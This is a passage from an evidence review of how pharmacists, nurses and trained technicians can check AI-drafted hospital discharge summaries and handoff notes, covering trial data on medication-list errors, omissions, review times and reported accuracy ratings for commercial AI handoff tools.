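This makes the trial better evidence for having pharmacists write the section than for having them review it. A pharmacist who writes the list starts from the patient's medicines, while a reviewer starts from another person's selection of them. This probably matters most for omissions, which were the most common error in the trial. A hospital that followed the Melbourne arrangement closely would have the pharmacist write the medication section and the AI tool draft the rest of the summary.

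Jošt and colleagues found similar results in Slovenia. Clinically important medication errors at discharge affected 9.3 percent of 225 patients on a ward where pharmacists reconciled medicines as part of routine care, and 61.9 percent of 189 patients on four other wards. Here too, pharmacists prepared the documents and physicians approved them. The trial was not randomised, although patients went to whichever ward had a free bed. The assessors knew which ward each patient had been on, and the definition of an error favoured the pharmacists, who had been told to explain every intentional change. A more recent randomised trial in orthopaedic surgery patients, reported by Drug Topics (2026), also found fewer unintended discrepancies when pharmacists reconciled medicines and counselled patients at discharge.

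### When pharmacists review a doctor's draft

Another Melbourne hospital came closer to testing review. *Pharmacist–Physician Collaboration to Improve the Accuracy of Medication Information* (Elliott, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes how its doctors imported the electronic discharge prescription into the summary and typed in the changes. Pharmacists were already checking the prescriptions, but they and the doctors often corrected the paper copy. Nobody made sure that the doctor also corrected the electronic version, so a summary could repeat an error that a pharmacist had already found.

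In 2015 the hospital asked pharmacists on seven wards to open the summary as well. They corrected the medication list, added missing explanations for changes, and inserted a statement that they had verified the list. The share of summaries with a clinically significant discrepancy in the list fell from 43 to 15 percent. The share of significant medication changes that were both stated and explained rose from 49 to 67 percent, which left a third unexplained or not mentioned.

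These figures come from audits before and after the change, without a control group. The auditors also treated the prescription that the pharmacist had reconciled as the correct list, so they would have missed any drug the pharmacist had missed. On the other hand, the figures for 2015 include summaries that no pharmacist reached. Only 47 percent carried the statement of verification, although pharmacists may have looked at some of the others.

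Pharmacists often tried to open a summary and found that the doctor hadn't started it, or was still editing it and had locked everyone else out. An AI tool could help with the first problem by drafting the summary early, as Stanford's did every morning. But if the team changes a prescription that afternoon, both the draft and the pharmacist's approval of it go out of date.

The hospital continued the practice only on its four aged care wards, where patients stayed longer and fewer left each day. Before the change, 44 percent of summaries on these wards had a significant discrepancy. The figure fell to 12 percent in 2015 and was 24 percent in 2017, when pharmacists no longer had a project officer to support them. The apparent rise after 2015 may be due to chance, as the samples were small.

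### The errors pharmacists make

Pharmacists at a London teaching hospital write at least three-quarters of the discharge medication orders, which a physician then checks and signs. Onatade, Sawieres and colleagues (2017), in *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders*, examined 4,258 of these orders, written by 51 pharmacists, as sent to the dispensary. They found ten errors. In one, a patient already taking an antibiotic received a second one for no clear reason. The other nine were omissions, four of which involved medicines taken only when needed, such as a salbutamol inhaler for a teenager with cystic fibrosis. One child went home without glucose gel and glucagon, which treat low blood sugar, and a senior pharmacist thought this omission could cause temporary harm. A physician who rated the same errors expected no harm from any of the ten.

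This is an error rate of 0.2 percent. Onatade and colleagues cite another British study of electronic prescribing that found errors in 8 percent of doctors' discharge orders. But the two figures come from different hospitals, and pharmacists in the London study both looked for the errors and decided what counted as one. They would also have missed any mistake that a physician had pointed out before the pharmacist printed the list.

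Pharmacists' results were worse in the Melbourne trial, where 15 percent of their plans had at least one error. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. In both studies, most of the pharmacists' errors were omitted drugs (71 of 96 in Melbourne). A final signer with time for only one check of the pharmacist's work should therefore look for missing drugs, especially those the patient takes only when needed.

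### How long the work takes

At Gold Coast University Hospital in Australia, pharmacists on two wards drafted a reconciliation plan for a doctor to review and authorise. Soudah and colleagues measured a median of three minutes for this step. Patients left the ward a median of 78 minutes earlier than before the change, largely because the pharmacist no longer had to wait for a busy doctor to begin. The study covered only 116 patients, and a larger share of those treated after the change were on the cardiology ward, which may explain some of the time saved.

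The three minutes also exclude the time pharmacists spent recording medication histories, which they had done for 84 percent of these patients before the team confirmed the discharge. A hospital without that service would have to pay for it, although pharmacy technicians could collect many of the histories.

Doctors adjusted 14 of the 51 plans, ten of them because treatment had changed at the last minute. Those ten adjustments don't suggest that the pharmacist had made a mistake, but they mean that a hospital needs a way to reopen the medication section when a prescription changes after the pharmacist's approval.

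In Elliott and colleagues' study, reviewing and correcting a doctor's draft added a median of five minutes per patient, with a range of two to 16. Some acute wards discharged up to ten patients a day, which would mean about 50 extra minutes of work for a pharmacist with other duties. Lack of time was one reason so many summaries went unverified.

*Pharmacist-Led Discharge Care to Reduce Postdischarge Health Care Utilization* (Pevnick, Kennelty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large American trial of a fuller service, in which pharmacists spent a median of 67 minutes on each hospital stay, at an estimated cost of $101. That time included teaching patients about their medicines and telephoning them at home. The three- and five-minute figures are more relevant to a hospital deciding whether pharmacists can check summaries, but they depend on the pharmacist already knowing the patient.

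### Fewer errors, similar readmissions

Better medication lists have not clearly kept patients out of hospital. In the Slovenian trial, 33.9 percent of the patients whose medicines a pharmacist had reconciled needed unplanned care or died within 30 days, compared with 27.8 percent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the pandemic had stopped recruitment at about half the planned number. *Clinical pharmacist intervention to improve medication safety for hip fracture patients* (Henriksen, Krogseth and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller Norwegian study. Medication information scored 12.3 out of 14 when a pharmacist contributed to the summary, compared with 7.2 for earlier patients. Readmissions and deaths did not differ, but with 108 patients the study could have detected only a very large effect.

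The American trial was large enough to be more informative. Pevnick and colleagues randomised 6,478 hospital stays by older adults who took many medicines or several high-risk ones. The researchers could trace visits to any hospital for patients in traditional Medicare. Among these patients, 25.6 percent of the pharmacist group and 26.4 percent of the usual-care group had an unplanned hospital or emergency visit within 30 days, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Putting pharmacists in charge of medication management as patients leave the hospital* (2026). The difference was not statistically significant.

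The trial did not compare having pharmacists with having none. Both groups were supposed to have their medicines reconciled on admission, and about 30 percent of the usual care group also had them reconciled at discharge. Patients in the pharmacist group often did not receive every part of the service.

Even perfect delivery might have made little difference to this outcome. Jošt and colleagues cite estimates that one in five readmissions within 30 days is related to medicines and that 40 percent of those are preventable, so better use of medicines could prevent about 8 percent of readmissions. Pevnick and colleagues had expected 27.5 percent of patients to return and planned a trial large enough to detect a drop of 2.5 percentage points. Preventing 8 percent of those returns would lower the figure by only about 2.2 points. The calculation is rough because the trial also counted emergency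 visits, but it suggests that readmission is a poor measure of whether a medication list is correct.

Patients who scored low on medication adherence and literacy did appear to benefit. Among 589 such patients, 18.3 percent of those in the pharmacist group returned, compared with 28.8 percent in usual care. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance. However, staff recorded low scores for 357 patients in the pharmacist group and only 245 in usual care, probably because pharmacists spent more time with their patients. The low scorers in the two groups may therefore have differed in other ways.

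Harm from medicines does not always bring a patient back to hospital. Pevnick and colleagues cite earlier trials in which similar services reduced adverse drug events after discharge. But much can still go wrong after a correct summary. *Hospital-initiated community pharmacist medication review post-discharge* describes two errors that pharmacists found once patients had gone home, and that checking the discharge summary would not have prevented. One pharmacy had mistakenly packed a patient's apixaban for once-daily use. Another patient had been missing furosemide because they assumed it was in the pack of sorted doses.

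### Lists drafted by AI

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had pharmacists check medication lists that AI had drafted for discharge summaries. In the Stanford pilot, physicians did the checking, and they used AI text in their final note for 57 percent of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested language models as an aid to people looking for prescribing errors, which is a different task from checking an AI draft.

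*Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested language models on medication reconciliation without a pharmacist, using 20 combinations of model and data format. In every combination, average precision (the share of listed drugs that were correct) was higher than average recall (the share of correct drugs that the model listed). The models therefore left drugs out more often than they added wrong ones. Most errors by doctors and pharmacists in the Melbourne trial were also omissions, so human checkers may be prone to the same kind of error as the AI drafts they check.

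The pattern of errors depends on the task. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a tool that recorded simulated medication histories from video. The tool got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and 36 of those were incorrect entries rather than omissions. It confused some combination products and recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. A pharmacist would need the original packets or pharmacy records to notice that one real drug had been mistaken for another, because both names look plausible on a list.

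AI may also do poorly on the questions that pharmacists have to refer to others. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system on the records of 277 patients in England. It failed mainly because it reasoned poorly about the patient's circumstances, and less often because of gaps in its knowledge of drugs. For example, it sometimes applied standard guidelines without adjusting for the individual. Such a system might give the usual dose of apixaban correctly but miss that the woman's doctors plan to reconsider it in two weeks.

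Given these gaps, an AI draft is probably safest when used as a second list. The pharmacist would reconcile the medicines from the sources, write the section, and only then compare it with the draft. Any drug that appeared in only one of the two would need an explanation. This would take longer than correcting the draft, but the pharmacist would be less likely to repeat its omissions.

AI can also save time earlier in the process. Carle Health, a hospital group in Illinois, has used it since 2021 to collect medication histories from community pharmacies and enter them in patients' records, according to Pharmacy Times' *Just Culture Meets AI*. This gives pharmacists and technicians more time to interview patients and resolve discrepancies.

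## Assigning care and handoff content to nurses

A nurse can check many claims in a summary by looking at the patient, while a pharmacist reconciling medicines works mainly from lists and an interview. In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* (King, Shambe and Abraham, 2023), 11 nurses described handing over surgical patients and said that being at the bedside let them detect complications quickly. This access also helps them check a summary, particularly where the record is sparse or out of date.

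### What a nurse can verify at the bedside

The claims in this table are invented, but they cover the usual nursing content of a discharge summary or handoff note.

| Content | Claim in a draft | How the nurse can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | "Walks independently" | Watch the patient walk to the bathroom |
| Skin and wounds | "Skin intact" | Look at the heels, lower back and any dressings |
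| Lines and drains | "IV line removed" | Look at the patient's arms |
| Diet | "Eating normally" | Recall what the patient ate and whether swallowing caused coughing |
| Oxygen | "No longer needs oxygen" | Measure oxygen levels at rest and after walking |
| Mental state | "Alert and oriented" | Ask the night staff and family as well as talking to the patient |
| Teaching | "Understands wound care" | Ask the patient to explain or demonstrate it |
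| Equipment and follow-up at home | "Walker arranged, daughter will help" | Ask the daughter whether the walker has come and what she can do |

A care or handoff claim can match the source record and still be wrong. Suppose a physiotherapist writes on the second day that a patient walks independently, but by the fifth day the patient needs help walking. If nobody charts the change, a draft that repeats the physiotherapist's note will pass a check against the record, but the nurse should still correct it. The nurse should also add the new observation to the record. Otherwise the next draft will repeat the old statement, and an AI checker may flag the correction as a fabrication because nothing in the record supports it.

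Nurses know best what happened on their own shifts. The nurse on duty on the day of discharge may have met the patient only that morning, and a colleague may have done the teaching two days earlier. Looking or asking again is therefore safer than relying on memory, and nurses need to be able to mark a claim as unconfirmed, not just right or wrong.

### The missing pressure injury

In the invented case, the draft leaves out the pressure injury on the woman's heel. A nurse who examines her skin before reading the draft will notice the omission.

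The nurse can then supply most of the missing entry: where the injury is, its size and depth, when it appeared, which dressing is on it and how to keep pressure off the heel. The entry also has to name who will change the dressing. A 79-year-old with a painful knee may not be able to see or reach her heel, so without this information the wound could go untreated until someone happens to look.

The omission may come from the choice of sources. A tool that drafts from doctors' notes alone will miss an injury that only the nurses charted. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a handoff tool at three Taiwanese hospitals that takes the type, location and size of each wound from the nurses' own assessments. That tool would probably include the heel injury if someone had charted it. If nobody had, the model is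 instructed to write "No wound assessment records available", which a hurried reader could take to mean the skin was intact.

### Checking a handoff note item by item

Suppose the woman stays one more night, and an AI tool drafts an I-PASS handoff note for the night nurse. The outgoing nurse could check the note in this order.

1. **Illness severity.** The draft calls her stable. The nurse compares this with how she looks now and with her latest pulse and blood pressure, because another bleed could change both.
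2. **Patient summary.** The nurse checks her skin, lines, oxygen, diet, mobility and mental state at the bedside, and confirms the events of the shift. The draft's account of what caused the bleed goes to the physician.
3. **Action list.** Each task needs a time and a person, such as a heel dressing at 10 p.m. and a blood count at 6 a.m. The nurse also confirms that anything marked as done has happened, since the AI scribes that Fox and colleagues studied sometimes recorded planned tests as completed.
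4. **Situational awareness and contingency planning.** The note should list the signs of another bleed, such as black stools or dizziness, and say whom to call.
5. **Synthesis by the receiver.** The night nurse restates the plan and asks questions. "Who is looking after the heel once she goes home?" would expose a gap that neither the draft nor the outgoing nurse had noticed.

The read-back mainly tests whether the night nurse has understood the note. If the note wrongly lists apixaban as permanently stopped and the night nurse repeats this, the outgoing nurse will notice the mistake only if they know the gastroenterologist's plan. Two nurses can easily agree on a false statement, which is one reason a second nurse's check works best when it is independent.

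Handing off at the bedside lets both nurses compare the note with the patient. *Investigating nurses' perception of bedside handoff* describes one such format, ISHAPED, whose last two steps are error prevention and dialogue. Bedside handoffs take time, though. Staff in *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* worried that I-PASS would lengthen their handoffs, and the adapted version moved the read-back until after all the patients had been discussed and kept it very brief. The receiver then has to remember several patients at once, so small mistakes about any one of them are more likely to go unnoticed.

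### The HCA tool and its 86 percent

Nurses already review AI summaries in routine work. Oracle released AI-generated nursing summaries to American nurses in September 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool*). HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital company in the United States, developed the best-known handoff tool, Nurse Handoff, with Google. In its first trial, at two hospitals, the outgoing nurse reviewed and edited the tool's draft before passing it on (Healthcare Brew, 2024, *HCA Healthcare pilots Google AI to aid handoff documentation*).

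Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* explains that the tool displays the patient's record and the AI text side by side. Early testers marked text that was unnecessary, repetitive or inaccurate, and pointed out what was missing. In KFF's *AI at Scale* (2026), HCA's chief transformation officer, Michael Schlosser, said that nurses did this with hundreds of mock handoffs based on real patient data. If several nurses marked the same notes, their marks could show which errors nurses tend to find and which they overlook, but HCA and Google appear to have published only overall ratings.

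The most widely repeated rating comes from Google, which wrote that nurses testing the tool at one HCA facility had "rated it as 86% factual and 90% helpful". Google didn't give the number of nurses or notes, or explain the scale. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA and Google built a nurse-approved AI tool* changed "factual" to "accurate", and *Giving Report* then attributed the 86 percent accuracy to pilot use in five hospitals. The original figure might be an average score, the share of notes that nurses accepted or the share of nurses who were satisfied. It doesn't mean that 14 percent of the claims were wrong, and it doesn't measure how many wrong claims the nurses caught.

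HCA has since reported better results. By May 2026 the tool was in 12 hospitals, and Schlosser told KFF that reports of handoff-related safety events had fallen by 80 percent. HCA Healthcare's *Industry-Leading Innovation Produces Industry-Leading Outcomes* (2026) reports a reduction of 83 percent, from a 2025 study, and a combined rating of 95 percent for factuality, coverage, coherence, conciseness and helpfulness. A real fall in handoff errors of that size would matter far more than the ratings, but the figures count only events that staff chose to report, and HCA gives neither the number of reports nor a comparison with similar hospitals that lacked the tool. Reports would also fall if nurses trusted the notes more and noticed fewer mistakes.

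### What nurses changed in Taiwan

The Taiwanese study is much larger and discloses more about its methods. From October to December 2024, nurses at the three hospitals confirmed about 326,000 handoff documents drafted by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They edited roughly 73 percent of them, and the rate ranged from 51 to 86 percent across hospitals, shifts and months. One hospital's counts of edited documents are identical for October and November on all three shifts, which suggests a copying error, but correcting it would probably barely change the total.

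These figures show that most nurses did more than click "Confirm". Chen and colleagues did not classify the edits, so a nurse who corrected a false statement counts the same as one who added an observation or changed a word. The unedited drafts are just as hard to interpret, because a nurse might leave a draft alone after checking it carefully or after barely reading it.

Average completion times fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes per patient in the month before the tool arrived to 1.2–2.5 minutes afterwards, including the seconds the model took to write the draft. Nurses therefore spent less than two and a half minutes, on average, reviewing a document that could cover laboratory results, scans, wounds, consultations and recommendations. This may be enough for someone who has just spent a whole shift caring for the patient, but the study didn't measure how many errors remained.

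The team did find one kind of error while testing the tool. When organising patients' vital signs, the model sometimes added an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers tightened the instructions and required nurses to review every note, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so the tool now displays vital signs directly from the record. Other hospitals could do the same, since it makes little sense to have a model rewrite a number and a nurse check it when ordinary software can copy it exactly.

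The tool also drafts nursing recommendations, which nurses used to write themselves. These are advice, such as which problems to watch and what to do first, so the nurse has to decide whether they suit the patient as well as check their accuracy.

### Nurses' opinions of AI handoffs

Vald, Sermet and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐powered nursing handoffs*, invited 2,118 nurses at the University of Iowa's hospitals and clinics to comment on a report template, and 108 answered. The survey included one sample report that GPT-4o wrote from a research database of hospital records. The median ratings were 2 out of 5 for trust in AI reports, 2 for comfort with using them, and 3 for their expected usefulness. Only 5 percent of the invited nurses responded, so the results may not represent the others. The survey also did not ask anyone to look for errors.

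The ratings of individual items are more useful for designing a check. Nurses rated code status (whether staff should attempt resuscitation) at 4.38, allergies at 4.36 and the signs that should prompt a call to a doctor at 4.17. Skin conditions averaged below 4. Children's nurses were the largest named group of respondents, and nurses who look after frail older people might well rate skin higher. A hospital that used these ratings to shorten its template could remove the prompt for a nurse to mention the woman's heel.

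In another comparison, on a children's surgical service, three nurses scored AI-generated and physician-written summaries on nine qualities. The AI summaries did better overall and on seven of the qualities, including thoroughness and organisation, but the physicians' summaries did better on accuracy and being up to date. Agreement among the nurses was only slight or fair. A hospital that looked only at the overall preference could easily choose the less accurate summaries.

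In the editorial *Artificial Intelligence in Nurse Handover*, Singh, Ahmed and Nashwan (2026) write that there is still limited evidence that AI reduces handoff errors, and they recommend that nurses verify AI summaries. That advice assumes nurses know what they are responsible for. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a critical report from the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) found that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. With a written scope, nurses would at least know which claims to verify.

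### Errors in AI handoffs

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), a study at NYU Langone Health, GPT-4 drafted I-PASS notes for 50 patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. Emergency clinicians rated the notes during their shifts and raised safety concerns about the notes for three patients (6 percent). They noted six omissions of medicines, laboratory results or other essential details. In eight comments, they disagreed with how the AI had described the patient's stability, vital signs or diagnostic work-up.

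A bedside nurse could check the vital signs and has good reason to question the word "stable", while a physician should check the work-up. But the study didn't test nurses. The clinicians sending the patients rated the notes, and they could fill in gaps from memory because they already knew the details. The ward staff, who would have had to rely on the notes, did not rate them and might have noticed different omissions.

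To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually plant them. No published study appears to have planted errors in AI handoff notes and counted how many of them nurses found. In a related study, *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, two clinician educators read aloud five scripted handoffs from the operating room to intensive care while an AI tool wrote notes. They then searched the notes for omissions, additions, wrong statements and misplaced text. Because the scripts were fixed, other researchers could reuse the method to test nurses.

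*Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues, 2014) is the closest study with planted problems. The team built two simulated intensive care records, each containing 14 safety issues. In their earlier work with such simulations, everyday users of electronic records had missed most of the issues. Readers had to find safety issues in a full record rather than errors in a short summary, so nurses checking a handoff note might do better. Still, it would be unwise to assume that clinicians will notice an error just because it is on the screen.

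### Nurses as first reviewers

Researchers who study harm in hospitals have long had nurses read records first and physicians second. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, nurses and medical record analysts screened about 30,000 records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. They used 18 written criteria, such as an unplanned return to the operating room. Physicians then read the records that met at least one criterion, about a quarter of the total, and judged whether medical treatment had injured the patient. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's Global Trigger Tool, two reviewers, usually nurses, search each record for clues such as the use of an antidote, and a physician confirms what they find.

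Physicians in the Harvard study agreed reasonably well about whether treatment had caused an injury (kappa 0.61), but much less about whether the injury was due to negligence (kappa 0.24). Both questions required judgement, but judging negligence also required an opinion about the standard of care.

A hospital could use the same sequence for summaries, with written criteria for what a nurse escalates. The criteria should describe what a nurse can observe: the patient's condition differs from the draft, a wound or device is missing, the patient can't carry out the instructions, or two parts of the draft disagree. The nurse would report the woman's heel injury and the missing plan for its care, without having to decide whether better care would have prevented the injury. Escalated questions of judgement should go to the clinician responsible for the decision, because another physician might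 answer differently.

The physicians in these studies did not review the records that passed the first screen, so they could not catch anything the nurses missed. For the same reason, the escalation criteria for summaries should be broad, at least until the hospital has checked a sample of the drafts that nurses passed. Broad criteria will produce more false alarms, but a physician can dismiss most of them in less time than it takes to reread a whole summary.

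### Why medicines should stay with the pharmacy

Studies of medication histories suggest that it would be a mistake for a hospital short of pharmacists to ask nurses to verify the medication section, even though nurses give patients their medicines every day. *Comparing medication histories obtained by pharmacy technicians and nursing staff* (Arrison, Merritt and Powell, 2020) cites a study in which nurses made 0.09 errors per drug, compared with 0.03 for pharmacists, pharmacy technicians and pharmacy students. For patients taking ten drugs each, this is almost one error per history for nurses and about one error in every three histories for pharmacy staff.

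Arrison and colleagues found a larger gap in the emergency department of a hospital in Georgia. Of 102 medication histories taken by a pharmacy technician, 94.1 percent were accurate, compared with 57.8 percent of another 102 taken by nurses. The nurses' histories contained 131 discrepancies and the technician's contained seven. Fifteen of the nurses' discrepancies and one of the technician's involved blood thinners or insulin and could have led to a medication error. Most discrepancies were drugs left out or drugs the patient was not taking.

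The comparison favoured the technician, who was the only one studied and had received special training. The pharmacy resident who judged the histories knew who had taken each. The nurses were also looking after patients, and a call to a community pharmacy could take up to 30 minutes. But *Roles and impact of pharmacy technicians on hospital wards*, a systematic review, also describes several studies in which technicians reduced discrepancies compared with the usual work of nurses or physicians. Lack of time probably explains part of the difference, and a nurse preparing a patient for discharge would be short of time too.

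Nurses can still report what they see and hear. If the woman asks a nurse whether she can take her ibuprofen again, or the nurse sees a packet in her bag, the nurse should tell the pharmacist. The pharmacist can then add the drug to the history, and the physician can make sure the summary includes an instruction to avoid it.

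## Assigning look-up facts to reviewers without clinical training

Pharmacists check the medicines in a summary and nurses check the care, but some of the remaining facts don't require either profession. In the invented case, these are ten of the draft's 40 claims, which cover dates, laboratory values and appointments. They need only an accuracy check, so a hospital could give them to a transcriptionist, a pharmacy technician or a trained clerk. This would save clinicians' time, but it is safe only if the reviewer finds about as many errors as an expert would. The best evidence comes from dictation and pharmacy work, where people with less training already do some of the checking.

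### Transcriptionists and dictated notes

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that doctors at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers counted the errors at each stage by comparing all three versions with their own transcript of the recording. Two physicians decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change a reader's understanding of the note and so affect the patient's future care.

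Seventy-five of the notes were discharge summaries. The percentages in this table are net reductions, since editing a note can also add errors.

| Errors in 75 discharge summaries | Software draft | After transcriptionist | After physician | Removed by transcriptionist | Share of the rest removed by physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 3,892 | 195 | 163 | 95% | 16% |
| Clinically significant | 248 | 13 | 6 | 95% | 54% |
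| Medicines | 127 | 14 | 6 | 89% | 57% |
| Diagnoses | 76 | 9 | 9 | 88% | 0% |
| Physical examination | 30 | 14 | 14 | 53% | 0% |
| Laboratory tests | 50 | 2 | 2 | 96% | 0% |

The transcriptionists removed 235 of the 248 clinically significant errors, and the physicians removed seven more. These counts don't show that transcriptionists are better checkers, because the physicians saw each note only after the transcriptionists had removed the easy errors, and no group of physicians corrected the software's drafts on their own. The physicians were also probably relying on memory instead of the recording, and half the notes waited at least 23 hours for a signature.

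Transcriptionists made most of the improvement that *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write notes from consultations, attributes to human review. The review reports that the share of notes with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Those figures come from Zhou and colleagues and cover all 217 notes, but the share had already fallen to 14.7 percent before any physician looked at them. A hospital that has only a physician check its AI drafts should not expect the same improvement.

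Across all the notes, the transcriptionists' corrections reduced errors in clinical information from 1,288 to 124 and errors in ordinary English from 6,873 to 337. An error in clinical information was therefore about twice as likely to remain, and the clinical share of all errors rose from 15.8 to 26.9 percent.

The surviving errors probably looked right. The software once turned "lamotrigine therapy" into "layman will try therapy", which any reader would question. In the discharge summaries, transcriptionists removed 98 percent of the errors the researchers classed as nonsense, compared with 94 percent of the deletions, which often leave a readable sentence. One instruction for oxycodone, a strong painkiller, lost the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. A patient who followed the signed version would take the drug every four hours,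 even when they weren't in pain. A reviewer without clinical training should therefore compare every clinical detail with its source, even those that seem correct.

When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a marked blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still had these blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The transcriptionists were right to refer the words to an expert, but the physicians signed these notes without filling in the blanks.

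The study measured only whether the notes matched the recordings. A wrong dose did not count as an error if the doctor had dictated it and the transcriptionist typed it faithfully. Physicians added information to 59 notes before signing and deleted some from 37, changes that a transcriptionist with only the recording could not have known to make. The error counts are also likely to be a little low, because in a sample that two annotators both examined, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found.

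Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2016, so the number of errors in the drafts is a poor guide to the accuracy of current software. Its output still needs careful checking, though. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a recent review, found that independent audits often identified more errors than users had noticed.

### Technicians and medication histories

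Pevnick, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Improving admission medication reconciliation with pharmacists or pharmacy technicians*, tested technicians on a task with no single source, unlike that of a transcriptionist, who compares one recording with one text. The trial took place in the emergency department of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and is separate from the later one on discharge care. It included 306 patients with complicated medical needs, who had an average of 15 medicines on file.

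The researchers randomly assigned the patients to three groups. All received usual care, in which nurses and doctors recorded patients' medicines with varying thoroughness. In one group a pharmacist also took a medication history, and in another a pharmacy technician did, usually before the doctor ordered any medicines for the hospital stay.

The technicians began with the drug list in the hospital's record, interviewed the patient and family, and looked at pill bottles and nursing home records. If these sources conflicted, the technicians contacted relatives, pharmacies or doctors until they had settled the differences. They then presented the drug history to a pharmacist, who decided whether any source needed another look. Only the pharmacist could enter the history in the record, so a pharmacist reviewed every drug.

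The next day, an expert pharmacist took a fuller history and used it to find errors in the first one. The researchers then looked for the errors that had led to a wrong order.

| Average per patient | Usual care | Pharmacist | Technician, with pharmacist's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the history | 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Serious or life-threatening errors in the history | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
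| Resulting errors in hospital orders | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The expert pharmacists started from the history already taken, so they might have repeated some of its mistakes. They also knew who had taken it, and some were study authors, so they might have searched harder for errors in the usual care group. Still, bias is unlikely to explain a gap of more than six errors per patient.

The comparison between technicians and pharmacists is less certain, because the researchers did not design the trial to show that the two were equivalent. Based on the published averages and their spread, technicians could plausibly make anywhere from half an error fewer per patient than pharmacists to two-thirds of an error more. At the upper end, technicians would make almost 50% more errors than pharmacists, but still far fewer than under usual care.

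The 1.5 errors also reflect the combined work of a technician and a pharmacist. The trial therefore supports having technicians do the work under supervision, but it can't show how accurate they would be alone. In a separate timing study, histories took an average of 79 minutes in the technician group and 59 in the pharmacist group, a difference that could be due to chance. Using technicians was no cheaper once the researchers counted the cost of supervision. Less expensive reviewers therefore won't necessarily save a hospital money, though it might still prefer to use them if pharmacists are scarce.

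### Technicians and dispensed medicines

The simplest of these tasks is to check that a pharmacy has put the right product in the bag. Andreski, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice*, studied this check in Wisconsin, where state law had required a pharmacist to do it. In a pilot that began with 16 community pharmacies, one technician filled the prescription and a second, specially trained technician checked only that the drug, dose, form and quantity were correct. A pharmacist still did the clinical check and was also responsible for the computer entry.

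Before the change, a second person rechecked 12,891 products that pharmacists had approved and found errors in 0.16 percent, or about 21. Afterwards, pharmacists rechecked 27,447 products that technicians had approved and found errors in 0.01 percent, or about three.

Several features of the pilot favoured the technicians. They could not check medicines that the pharmacy mixed itself, deliveries, or any prescription that needed a computer override, for example because a product code had changed. The organisers had mostly approached pharmacies with an excellent record, and the pharmacies reported their own errors. A trade association for chain pharmacies and the state's pharmacy society paid for the study. An earlier pilot in Iowa, which Andreski and colleagues also describe, found errors in 0.27 percent of products checked by pharmacists and 0.51 percent of those checked by technicians, a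 difference that was not statistically significant. The two pilots suggest that technicians are about as accurate as pharmacists at this task, but do not establish that they are better.

Error rates like these also depend on how many mistakes there are to find. If the technician who fills the prescriptions gets 999 out of 1,000 right, a colleague who approves everything without looking will be 99.9 percent accurate. The pilot shows that few errors got through, but not what share of the errors the technicians caught. Andreski and colleagues cite a 1991 study at three Minnesota hospitals that planted errors among the medicines, which is a better test of the person checking.

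The evidence has satisfied regulators. Wisconsin has since made the arrangement permanent. The Iowa Legislature's *Technology-Assisted Technician Product Verification Programs* (2025) allows pharmacies that offer clinical services to have certified technicians do the final check with the help of technology.

### Conditions for a reliable check

The transcriptionist checked against the recording, and the technician checking a product used the prescription. The technicians who took histories had many sources, so they kept asking until the sources agreed and then showed the history to a pharmacist. A reviewer of clinical summaries needs either one named source for each claim or a rule for choosing among several.

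The questions were also closed. "Does this text match what the doctor said?" and "Is this the drug on the prescription?" both have right answers that do not depend on medical opinion. Taking a history is more open, because the technician has to discover drugs that nobody has mentioned. But the questions about each drug are still factual, such as whether the patient takes it and at what dose, and the technician does not have to decide whether the patient should take it.

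In both pharmacy studies, technicians were trained for the specific task and tested before they were allowed to work. At Cedars-Sinai, trainees spent eight to 16 hours in the classroom, watched an expert take at least five histories, and then took at least five more under observation. Pharmacists had to take the same course. In Wisconsin, technicians had to check 1,000 prescriptions with at least 99.8 percent accuracy, a standard that the pharmacists' own 0.16 percent error rate would only just have met. Small pharmacies needed weeks or months for one technician to complete this test. Other hospitals have required very different amounts of training. *Roles and impact of pharmacy technicians on hospital wards* lists five days for reconciliation at a Canadian children's hospital and 50 hours for teaching patients about their medicines at an Australian hospital.

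Reviewers' work still has to be audited after they finish training. The Wisconsin pharmacists rechecked at least 5 percent of each technician's work every day. Audits of this size would catch a technician who had stopped paying attention, but not a small decline in accuracy. If a technician checked 100 products a day and missed one error in every 1,000 products, an audit of five products a day would find a missed error about once every 200 working days.

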